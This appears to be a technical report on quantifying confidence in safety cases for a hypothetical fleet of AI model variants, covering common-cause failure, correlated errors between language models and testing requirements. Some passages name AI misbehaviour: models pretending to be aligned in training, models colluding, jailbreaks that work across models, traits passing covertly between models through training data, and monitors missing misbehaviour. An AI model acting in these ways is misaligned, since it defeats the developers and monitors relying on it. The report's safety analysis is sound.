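In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for calculating numerical confidence. When they slightly altered the inventors' own examples, every method produced implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of these results and argue that Assurance 2.0 avoids them.

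In one group of examples, 19 of 20 subclaims have high confidence and one has very low confidence, yet many of the methods still give high confidence in the claim they support. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their own averaging rule would do the same, but they reply that the argument would fail the test of soundness before anyone applied the rule, because an assessor could not judge the weak subclaim true.

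In another example, two subclaims have confidence levels of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger one into ten smaller subclaims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% though nothing about the system has changed. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole campaign. That is true of testing, but assessors still have to notice the split and lower their confidence in each piece.

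In another example, a system's safety depends on a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, one method's figure for the system's safety fell only from about 90% to 86%. Assurance 2.0 multiplies by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete, so the figure would drop to 0.009%, and the assessor would have rejected the argument anyway.

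The defence works against a single bad claim but is weaker against many fairly good ones. A subclaim with a 50% chance of being true plainly fails the test of soundness, but one at 99% presumably passes, and so do 29 others like it. As in the preface paradox, the assessor has then accepted every premise of a valid argument, even though the chance that all 30 are true may be only 70%.

Averaging confidence across the claims would hide how doubt builds up. If a developer gives each of its 20 variants a safety claim at 99%, the average is 99%, but the chance that all 20 claims are true is 82% if they are independent and could be as low as 80% if they are not. An average suits alternatives of which only one will occur, such as different operating conditions, but all 20 variants run at once and all must be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the product of the confidences and the sum of doubts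 as supplementary warnings, but for a claim about all models, these should be the main calculation.

Many practitioners would rather not use numbers. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes an alternative called Baconian probability, which records how many of the identified doubts the developer has resolved. A case with 118 of 120 doubts resolved scores 118|120. This is not a probability of 98%, because the two remaining doubts might be trivial or fatal, and nobody knows how many doubts the reviewers missed.

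Describing confidence in words also has risks. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted "fair chance" differently. They also mention the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical estimates that left out engineers' serious concerns. Hobbs and colleagues take a sensible middle course by treating the confidence figures as starting points and looking only at how much the result changes when one of them changes.

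### The multiple-stage fallacy

A different objection is that multiplying many probabilities together gives misleading results, whatever the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who wants an event to look unlikely breaks it into stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them. Six stages at 50% each give the event a probability of only 1.6%.

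*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's three complaints about how people estimate the probability of an event by breaking it into stages. They multiply the stages' separate probabilities, when they should ask how likely each stage is given that the earlier ones have happened. They forget that the event could happen in other ways. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so almost any long list of stages produces a small number. Yudkowsky adds that conditioning on earlier stages is hard even for people who know they should do it, because imagining an unlikely candidate winning four stages of a contest does not change their views as much as watching it happen would.

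Yudkowsky's two examples were the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination and jefftk's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. He called the second "ridiculous and egregious". jefftk replied that each of his probabilities already assumed the earlier stages had gone well, that he saw only one realistic route to revival, and that he had wanted the answer to come out higher. He conceded that conditioning on imagined outcomes is difficult, and that his first version had so many categories of "other" failure that they alone added up to a 75% chance of failure. But he still thought it better to work through the stages than to guess at the whole. He pointed out that businesses routinely do this when they estimate how many visitors will complete each step towards a purchase.

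Both are partly right. The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying probabilities across stages is not itself a fallacy. The errors come from the numbers people put into it, and it matters for a safety case whether those errors make the result too high or too low.

If safety claims tend to be true together, multiplying their separate probabilities understates the chance that all of them are true, and the assessor ends up with too little confidence. The 30 claims with a shared assumption had an 86% chance of all being true, but multiplying their probabilities gave 74%. This error is on the cautious side, but it can still make a developer reject a good design or stop taking the numbers seriously.

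When the conjunction lists the steps to a disaster, the same error makes the disaster look less likely than it is. Suppose the severe outcome happens only if a variant attempts something harmful, the shared monitor misses it, the staff fail to notice, and nobody can contain the damage. If each step has a 10% chance in a given year, the product is 0.01%, far below the fleet's limit of 1%. But an attempt subtle enough to get past the monitor may well get past the staff. If the first step still has a 10% chance but each later step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the outcome is 1.25%, which exceeds the limit.

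Assuming independence can make an assessor both too pessimistic and too optimistic about the same safety case. A developer may list 30 claims that must all be true, and support one of them by arguing that an accident needs four unlikely steps. An assessor who assumes independence will underestimate the chance that all 30 claims are true, which is too pessimistic, and also the chance that all four steps happen, which is too optimistic. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

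Reluctance to use extreme probabilities also biases an assessment toward doubt. Some claims in a safety case are routine, such as the claim that the company deployed the same file it tested. An assessor who habitually gives such a claim 99%, when it deserves 99.99%, overstates the doubt a hundredfold. With enough of these claims, a critic could make the safety case for any system look weak. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a long list of ways for something to happen can make it seem nearly certain. A list of 30 doubts about a safety case can have the same effect, because a conjunction fails if any one of its claims is false.

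### When a false claim does no harm

If the claims together guarantee safety, the probability that they are all true is only a lower bound on the probability that the fleet is safe, because the fleet may also be safe when some of them are false. For example, a developer might claim that its monitor catches 99% of harmful attempts when it really catches 98.9%. The claim is false, so the argument is unsound, but the risk has hardly changed.

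Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report also distinguishes faults from failures. If a system without faults cannot fail, its chance of failing on a given demand is the chance that it has a fault multiplied by the chance that a faulty system fails. With 90% confidence that there are no faults, and a one in 100 chance of failure if there are, the overall chance is one in 1,000. An engineer who assumed that every fault leads to failure would have to put the chance of a fault at one in a billion to meet the target for catastrophic aircraft failures. Bloomfield and Rushby call that level of confidence "completely implausible".

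They use this to explain why aircraft are much safer than the confidence calculations suggest. A flight controller repeats its calculations many times a second, so a rare error affects one or two cycles before later ones correct it. Duplicate systems mask other errors. AI models benefit less from such protections, since an agent that has deleted a hospital's records cannot undo the deletion a fraction of a second later.

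In their 2025 report they give a formula for the overall risk:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it is not. Suppose that for the hypothetical fleet, R₁ is a 0.5% chance of the severe outcome in the year, and P is 74%, the figure for 30 independent claims. The fleet then stays within its 1% limit as long as R₂ is no more than about 2.4%. If R₂ is 10%, the overall risk is about 3%.

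If the developer knows nothing about R₂, it has to assume the worst, so almost all the doubt counts as risk. It would then need to keep the total doubt to about 0.5% or less, or one in 6,000 for each of the 30 claims. Evidence about what happens when a claim is false can therefore be more useful than slightly more confidence that the claim is true. A developer might get such evidence by switching off the monitor in a closed test and measuring how often the variants do something harmful.

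## How a shared design makes failures coincide

If each of the 20 variants has a 1% risk, the chance that at least one fails can be anywhere from 1% to 20%, depending on how often they fail together. Engineers at nuclear power stations face the same problem with backup equipment. A station may have several pumps, any one of which could cool the reactor, but a single maintenance error or flood can stop them all. This is a common-cause failure, in which one shared fault or event makes several units fail. In a fleet of AI models, the shared fault might be a flaw in the base model, a gap in the training data or a bug in the monitor.

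### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to calculate with common causes is the beta-factor model, which comes from nuclear reliability work. It splits each unit's chance of failure, p, into two parts. A share β (beta) comes from causes that hit every unit at once. The rest comes from causes that hit one unit alone. For N units:

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − βp) × (1 − (1 − β)p)^N

P(all fail) ≈ βp

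Suppose half of each variant's 1% annual risk of failure comes from a shared flaw that would make all 20 fail. That flaw has a 0.5% chance of causing failures during the year, and each variant has a separate 0.5% chance of failing on its own. The chance that none of these 21 independent events occurs is 0.995^21, or about 90%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 10%. The chance that all 20 fail together is about 0.5%, compared with one in 10^40 if the failures were independent.

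| Share of risk from the common cause (β) | Chance at least one variant fails | Chance all 20 fail together | Risk per variant that would keep the fleet within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% | Practically zero | 0.050% |
| 0.1 | 16.6% | 0.1% | 0.056% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 0.5% | 0.096% |
| 0.9 | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.35% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Even a small common cause accounts for almost all the risk that every variant fails together. With β at 0.1, all 20 variants fail together in one year out of 1,000, and making each variant's private faults rarer would barely change that. Private faults contribute more than the common cause to the chance of at least one failure, unless β is close to 1. A developer who proved that half the risk was shared could therefore allow each variant less than twice the risk for the same chance of at least one failure.

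In the model, a common cause affects every unit or none, but real causes often affect only some. If someone tampers with a data set that the developer used to adapt five of the 20 variants, those five may fail together while the other 15 keep working. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants now mostly use two more flexible models. The alpha-factor model has a separate parameter for the share of failure events in which exactly one unit fails, exactly two fail, and so on. The multiple Greek letter model keeps β and adds parameters such as the share of joint failures that reach a third unit.

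Estimating more parameters takes more data. Nuclear analysts can estimate their parameters from records of pumps and valves that failed in service. AI developers have no comparable record of severe failures, so any value of β for an AI fleet is an assumption. A safety case that uses β should show how its result changes as β varies from 0 to 1.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers once hoped to avoid common-cause failures by having separate teams write the same program from scratch. In N-version programming, N of these programs run on the same input and a voter takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently once in 1,000 runs, two or more fail on the same run only about three times in a million.

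*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

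Individually, the 27 programs were very good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight of them failed at once. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs by students from both universities, not just one.

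Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. This mistake made two or more programs fail on the same input only eight times. Other programs failed together because of mistakes that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. A reviewer therefore cannot infer how often two systems will fail together from the number of faults they share.

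Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes and answers them. The critics argued that the students had followed no set method and done too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own six-program experiment, which had only one identical pair among the 82 faults found before acceptance.

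Knight and Leveson replied that this experiment counted identical faults and did not test whether the programs failed together. They added that their students' programs were far more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA studies that published failure rates. They conceded, though, that the tests in one of those studies may have been deliberately hard. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics then ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

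The critics have better support for the narrower claim that a good process removes many shared faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 programs with 61 distinct faults, of which fewer than 12% were shared to any degree. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. For AI models, the closest thing to a specification may be the written rules and examples that describe how a model should behave, and a developer normally uses much the same ones for every variant.

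Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for the problem they studied. Their data suggest that extra versions still help, and they did not claim otherwise. By their published counts, two of their programs picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. A system that works whenever either program works would therefore fail about 50 times less often than a single program, but about 36 times more often than independence predicts.

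These are averages, but a developer has to make its safety case for one particular system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that voting among three of the 27 programs was on average about ten times as reliable as using one. But some sets of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

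Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave an explanation that needs no shared code and no communication between teams. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the chance that a newly written program fails on it. On any given input, two independently written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all the inputs that the programs will meet in use gives:

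P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the result with an invented task that has five possible inputs. The easiest makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure, while the others have difficulties from 10% to 70%. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

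The same reasoning applies to the agent with two watchdog models, where each of the three models misbehaves on one task in 1,000. If they fail independently, the fleet has a 2% chance of the severe outcome in a year. But suppose the models share only their workload, in which 99% of tasks never cause trouble and each model has an independent 10% chance of misbehaving on the remaining 1%. Each model still misbehaves on one task in 1,000 overall, but all three now misbehave together on one task in 100,000, which comes to 200 severe outcomes a year.

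Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the programs were written independently, but variants of one base model are not independent. They share the base model's flaws as well as the difficulty of the task, so their failures will probably coincide more often than the formula predicts. The formula also averages over ordinary use, whereas an attacker looks for the inputs most likely to cause a failure (those with the highest θ) and sends them to every model.

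A developer can try to choose designs that tend to fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), where teams must use different methods, such as different programming languages. The chance that a program written by method A and one written by method B both fail on the same input is the product of the methods' average failure rates plus the covariance between how hard inputs are for A and how hard they are for B. If inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The theory allows a negative covariance, but the developer has to show that it occurs.

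### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared errors in three datasets. The first contained the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The second contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. The third contained 20 models' ratings of how well the CV matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

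When both models in a pair got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, averaged across all pairs, compared with the 33% expected if each picked a wrong answer at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13%. Some agreement above these random rates is expected, because a well-written question includes a wrong answer that tempts everyone.

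Shared design increased the agreement modestly. On the Hugging Face data, after allowing for the other factors, a pair of models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and a pair with the same base architecture about 8 points more. Two accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure that adjusts for accuracy.

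Closely related models can agree far more often than these averages suggest. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built from the other by adding vision, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A customer who bought both to avoid relying on one supplier would have gained almost nothing on these questions.

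Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was often stronger for models from its own company. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of that gap is justified, since all 20 firms were filling the same job and some applicants were a poor fit.

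None of these percentages can serve as β, which concerns how often two models go wrong together. Kim and colleagues' main measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. That suits a voting system, where identical wrong answers can win the vote. It fits an all-models claim less well, because two models that cause different disasters on the same day have still both failed.

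Correlation in ordinary errors does not establish correlation in the rare, severe failures that matter for a safety case. A model usually gets an exam question wrong because it doesn't know the answer, but it might help with a cyberattack because someone has found a way round its safeguards, or because training gave it a goal that nobody intended. Such causes could be more widely shared than gaps in knowledge if they come from the base model, or less widely shared if the harm needs tools or access that only one variant has.

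The software experiments do not show which is more likely. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may remove the faults found in only one program and leave the shared ones, which would make the remaining failures more correlated. But in the experiment with 61 faults, most of the shared faults were easy to find. Until there is evidence about severe failures, the cautious course is to make the less favourable assumption in each calculation. That means assuming that no two variants fail in the same year when estimating the chance that any variant fails, and that safeguards fail together when estimating the chance that several all fail.

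### Traits and attacks that pass between models

Related models can also acquire the same flaw after the developer has separated them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect they called subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. They told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the results. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, even though its training data contained only numbers.

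Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They did not find it when teacher and student came from different base models. One variant in a fleet could therefore pass a flaw to another through training data that looks harmless, and a filter that searches the data for mentions of the flaw would miss it.

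How widely this applies is in dispute. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is right, a developer could avoid the problem by training its variants without LoRA. The explanation is harder to check for OpenAI's models, because the company does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service. Experiments on how a fondness for cats spreads also give little idea of how readily a dangerous trait would spread.

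Researchers have repeatedly found that a jailbreak written for one model sometimes works on others, including models from other companies, although the success rate varies widely. Attackers can therefore develop a jailbreak on a model they run themselves, then try it on a whole fleet. In the beta-factor model, a prompt that works on all 20 variants is a common cause of failure, and attackers search for such prompts deliberately.

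### Whether alignment methods fail together

A developer might hope to protect the fleet by using several different methods to train its variants to behave well. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven alignment methods against seven conditions in which a method might fail. These include sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to be aligned during training, collusion between models, and good behaviour in training that does not carry over to new situations.

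The three methods that are cheapest to use share nearly all their weaknesses. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI system, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Of the seven weaknesses in the paper's analysis, the method that uses human ratings has five, and the other two methods have those five plus vulnerability to collusion. A developer who trained ten variants on human ratings and ten on AI ratings would therefore get little more protection than from using one method.

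Some combinations look better, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a model that is pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty and adjusts them. It could fail if a model pretends to be aligned early on, but it doesn't depend on models refusing to collude or on humans being able to judge difficult work. In the paper's detailed analysis, the one clear weakness the two methods share is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. Only one of the seven methods avoids that weakness, a proposal for an AI system that answers questions but does not pursue goals. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, who wrote the paper, think such a system would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable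 future.

The paper presents these conclusions as exploratory, and they rest on reasoning rather than experiment. If two methods share a weakness, the same condition could defeat both, but not necessarily at the same time. Still, a developer whose safety case counts two alignment methods as two layers of protection should name the conditions that would defeat both.

### What diversity costs

To limit how many variants share a flaw, a developer could build its 20 variants on four base models instead of one, with five variants on each. Suppose each variant still has a 1% risk, half of that risk comes from a flaw in its base model, and the four base models have unrelated flaws.

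| | One base model | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance at least one variant fails | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| Chance five or more fail together | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Chance all 20 fail together | 0.5% | About one in 1.6 billion |
| Base models to assess | 1 | 4 |

Diversity almost eliminates the chance that the whole fleet fails. But it slightly raises the chance that at least one variant fails, because four bases might contain a flaw instead of one. It also quadruples the chance that five or more variants fail. On these assumptions, diversity makes an all-models claim harder to prove.

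The figure of one in 1.6 billion also holds only if the four bases fail independently. If a tenth of the risk from each base came from something all four shared, such as the same web pages in their training data, all 20 variants would fail together in about one year out of 2,000. Given how often models from unrelated companies make the same mistakes, a reviewer should not accept that four bases are independent merely because different teams trained them.

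Using several base models is also expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, since N independent versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made programs cheap enough to write that people are experimenting with the idea again, but training and assessing a new frontier model are still expensive. If the developer splits a fixed assessment budget evenly across four bases, each gets a quarter of the scrutiny and may be more likely to keep a serious flaw. With a single base, one correction can help all 20 variants.

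Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 airliners, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that keeping versions separate would restrict conversation between software and system engineers, which itself helps guard against mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used diverse processors. Airbus did not rely on its diverse software to certify the aircraft, but treated it as an extra source of confidence. An AI developer could do the same, using different models where it can afford to but claiming no reduction in risk until it has measured one.

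Diversity is most useful where harm requires several things to fail at once. For instance, splitting a region's hospitals between two base models would keep some of their assistants running if one base failed. Similarly, building a monitor on a different base from the agents it watches makes it less likely that the same thing will mislead both, and adds only one more design to assess. The developer can check how much this helps by giving the monitor tasks on which the agents are known to have misbehaved and counting how often it misses the misbehavior.

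## How much testing each claim needs

The 1% risk for each variant in the invented fleet is an assumption, but a real developer has to establish the figure. The most direct way is to run a very large number of tasks in a closed environment that resembles real use and count the severe outcomes. The number of tasks needed depends heavily on which claim the developer wants to make.

### The rule of three

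Suppose a model fails each task independently with probability q. It completes n tasks without failing with probability (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. If n is 3/q, this probability is e^(−3), or about 5%.

By the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in n tasks can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n tasks. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, for example, the bound is about one failure in 1,000 tasks.

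Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that classical confidence, such as the 95% here, measures how strongly a test challenges an unreliable system. It is not the probability that the model is safe enough, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

The rule requires that the test tasks be representative, meaning that each kind comes up as often as it does in real use, and that their outcomes be independent.

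For one variant, a 1% yearly risk of failure means one failure in 100 million tasks. Showing that the risk is no higher than this takes 300 million tasks without a failure, as many as the variant performs in 300 years. Showing that the yearly risk is no higher than 0.05% takes 6 billion tasks without a failure.

A variant has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true yearly risk is 0.5%, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 300 million tasks without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true risk must be no more than about 0.035%. A developer can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but that raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test needs about 470 million tasks.

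### Testing the variants separately or together

If the developer divides the fleet's 1% limit equally among the variants and proves the resulting 0.05% limit for each, it needs 6 billion failure-free tasks per variant, or 120 billion in total.

It could instead test the fleet as a single system, drawing tasks from everything the fleet does, in proportion to use, and giving each task to the variant that would normally perform it. The fleet's limit is one failure in 2 billion tasks, so by the rule of three, 6 billion failure-free tasks are enough to show that the fleet meets it. Meeting the limit means that the expected number of failures in a year is at most 0.01, and by the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is also at most 0.01.

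Those 6 billion tasks include 300 million for each variant, the number needed to support a 1% risk claim for each one separately. If there are no failures, the same tests support both an each-model claim and an all-models claim at 1%.

The other 114 billion tasks are needed because the developer bounds each variant's failure rate separately and then adds the bounds. Each bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with that variant's results, so adding 20 of them assumes that every variant is as bad as its results allow. If every variant were exactly at its bound, the chance that all 20 would pass is 0.05^20, or about one in 10^26. A developer who ran all 120 billion tasks without a failure could pool the results and claim a fleet risk of 0.05%, one-twentieth of the limit.

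| Claim | Failure-free tasks per variant | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One variant has at most a 1% yearly risk | 300 million | 300 million |
| Each of the 20 has at most a 1% risk, taken one at a time | 300 million | 6 billion |
| The same 20 bounds all hold at once, with each variant judged separately | 600 million | 12 billion |
| The fleet has at most a 1% risk, tested as a whole | 300 million | 6 billion |
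| The fleet has at most a 1% risk, by proving 0.05% for each variant | 6 billion | 120 billion |

The 12 billion in the third row accounts for the greater chance of a false pass when many variants are each tested at 95% confidence. If all 20 variants were just over the 1% limit, each would have a 5% chance of passing its own test, and the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5%, the developer can divide that 5% equally among the variants, allowing 0.25% for each. The bound then rises from 3/n to about 6/n, so the number of tests doubles.

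The developer needs this correction if it will release the variants that pass and hold back the rest. If it commits in advance to release the fleet only when all 20 pass, 300 million tasks each are enough, because a fleet with even one variant over the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing. But a single failure then holds back all 20. An argument that adds up 20 separate bounds of 0.05% can't avoid the correction this way if the reviewer sees only the separate statements, because 20 doubts of 5% add up to 100%. The developer would then need 240 billion tasks.

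### What pooled evidence leaves out

Pooled evidence is test or usage data from several models counted together. It can show that the total risk is low, but not that every variant is about equally safe. After 6 billion failure-free tasks, one of the 20 variants could still account for the whole 1% risk, which would make it 20 times as dangerous as the fleet's average.

A pooled result holds only for the mix of use that the developer tested. If the dangerous variant's workload grows from one million tasks a year to ten million, the fleet's risk rises from 1% to about 9.5%, even though none of the models has changed.

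Problems are easiest to miss in variants with few users. If tests are sampled in proportion to use, the variant that performs 100 tasks a year and fails once in 100,000 gets only about 30,000 of the 6 billion tests, and it has a 74% chance of passing them all. The developer could show that its failure rate is below one in 100,000 by running 300,000 tests on it, which adds almost nothing to the total number of tests. A safety case that uses pooled evidence should therefore set a minimum number of tests for every variant, based on the risk its own customers face.

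### The limits of testing

Engineers faced these numbers long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about ten billion hours on average, or over a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

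AI developers are better placed in this respect, because copying a model costs almost nothing. If a test task takes a minute, 10,000 copies could run 6 billion tasks in a little over a year, though 120 billion would take 23 years. But someone or something also has to judge each result, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The damage from an AI agent's mistake might also not be visible until weeks after the task ends.

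A developer who argues from a falling failure rate may still need an impractical amount of testing, because each fix makes the next fault rarer and so slower to appear. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed its first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after 23 bugs were removed, but the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear. Zhao and colleagues also warn against basing safety claims on the falling rate at which human drivers take over from self-driving cars.

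In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art, and that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its requirements. The fleet's requirement is also close to the limit of what testing can show.

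### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor usually has some evidence about a model before testing it, such as its design, its training records or the results of other checks. Bayesian inference combines beliefs based on this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people can justify one, and when tests produce no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the details of the prior.

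With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what she is willing to defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than the engineering goal". The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is at or below the goal, ε, and let p be the higher rate that the safety claim allows. If there are no failures in n tests, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where an unsafe system is hardest to tell from a safe one. Her confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least:

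θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% classical confidence that a car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

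For the invented fleet, p is one failure in two billion tasks. If the goal is again 100 times stricter than the claim, the same formula gives these numbers of failure-free tasks for 95% confidence:

| Prior confidence that the fleet meets the goal | Failure-free tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4 billion |
| 50% | 5.9 billion |
| 90% | 1.5 billion |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows how much depends on the prior. In a self-driving car, the prior might rest on a simple backup system that stops the car safely and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. An AI developer has no record of how often models that passed similar checks turned out to be 100 times safer than required, so a reviewer should be wary of a figure like 90%. If the figure rests on faith in the base model, it is also a shared claim, so a mistake in it would affect all 20 variants.

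The conservative method can also require more testing than the classical one after failures. In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues suppose that cars have caused 43 deaths, and ask how many miles would still support a fatality rate 20% better than that of human drivers. The classical method requires about 5 billion miles, and the conservative one, with a 90% prior, requires about 79 billion. With this form of prior, no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal.

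A prior that is conservative for one purpose can be optimistic for another. The prior in the formula puts all the doubt just above the limit, so an estimate of the average risk based on it would leave out the chance that the true risk is far above the limit. The developer therefore has to choose the measure of safety first and then find the least favourable prior for that measure.

### When the tests are not independent

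Test suites for language models often contain many versions of the same prompt, sometimes written by another model from one template. If the fleet's 6 billion test tasks came in groups of 100 near-copies that always pass or fail together, they would count as only 60 million independent tests. The 95% bound on severe outcomes would then rise from 0.01 a year to one a year.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to an assessor who suspects that failures come in clusters. In one example, software passes 100,000 tests in a row. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, she can be 99% confident that the software fails at most 4.7 times in 100,000. If she instead gives a 0.35% probability to positive correlation, and cannot assume that the software might be free of faults, the 99% bound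 rises to one failure in ten.

Beyond a certain point, further passes reduce the assessor's confidence because they make worrying explanations for the clean record more likely. The test cases may all have been easy, or the program that marks the results may be missing failures, and in either case the software could keep passing however many tests were run. By contrast, software that just meets a goal of one failure in 100,000 has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, and the chance keeps falling as the run gets longer.

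A few failures can help because they show that the tests can find faults. A long run of passes afterwards can bring confidence close to certainty. Salako and Zhao recommend that, before testing starts, assessors gather enough other evidence to rule out the pessimistic explanations. For a fleet, this could mean planting known failures among the test results to check that the marking software, which all 20 variants probably share, catches them.

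### Recording what kind of failure occurred

When failures do occur, their number alone can mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can intervene when it should not, or fail to intervene when it should. If it makes neither mistake in testing, the distinction between them does not affect how much testing is needed.

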